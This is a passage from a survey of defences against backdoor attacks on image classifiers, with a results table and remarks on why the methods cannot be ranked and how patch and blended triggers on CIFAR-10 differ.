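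| Model-contrastive repair | 5% of training set | Target known, trigger reconstructed | 10 | 83.0 → 82.2 | 99.6 → 2.2 | 60.2 |
| Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense | About 5% | Target inferred | 1 | 92.3 → 90.7 | 88.9 → 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Simplex fine-tuning | 5% | Neither | 10 | 89.0 → 91.8 | 95.1 → 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Prototype-Guided Robust Learning | 10 images per class | Neither | 5 | 92 → 92 | 100 → 1 | 66 |
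| Decoy branch | None | Neither | 10 | 90.5 → 89.9 | 99.9 → 0.0 | 1.9 |

The methods cannot be ranked from the table because their networks, patches and poisoning rates differ. For the two methods that train a new model, the "before" figures come from ordinary training on the same poisoned data. Ordinary fine-tuning also raised accuracy, to 91.6%, so the rise after simplex fine-tuning is not specific to the simplex.

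The adaptive attacks differ even more. The first two methods were tested against the same attack, which was not designed for either of them. The attack on Prototype-Guided Robust Learning was tailored to that defence and would have worked almost as well without any poisoning.

A fixed patch is also an easy test for a defense. In experiments by Amula and colleagues on CIFAR-10, ordinary fine-tuning reduced the success rate of a patch attack from 88.9% to 8.4%, but left that of a blended trigger at 92.4%. Their method lowered the blended trigger's success rate to 4.9%, but also reduced clean accuracy by seven points.
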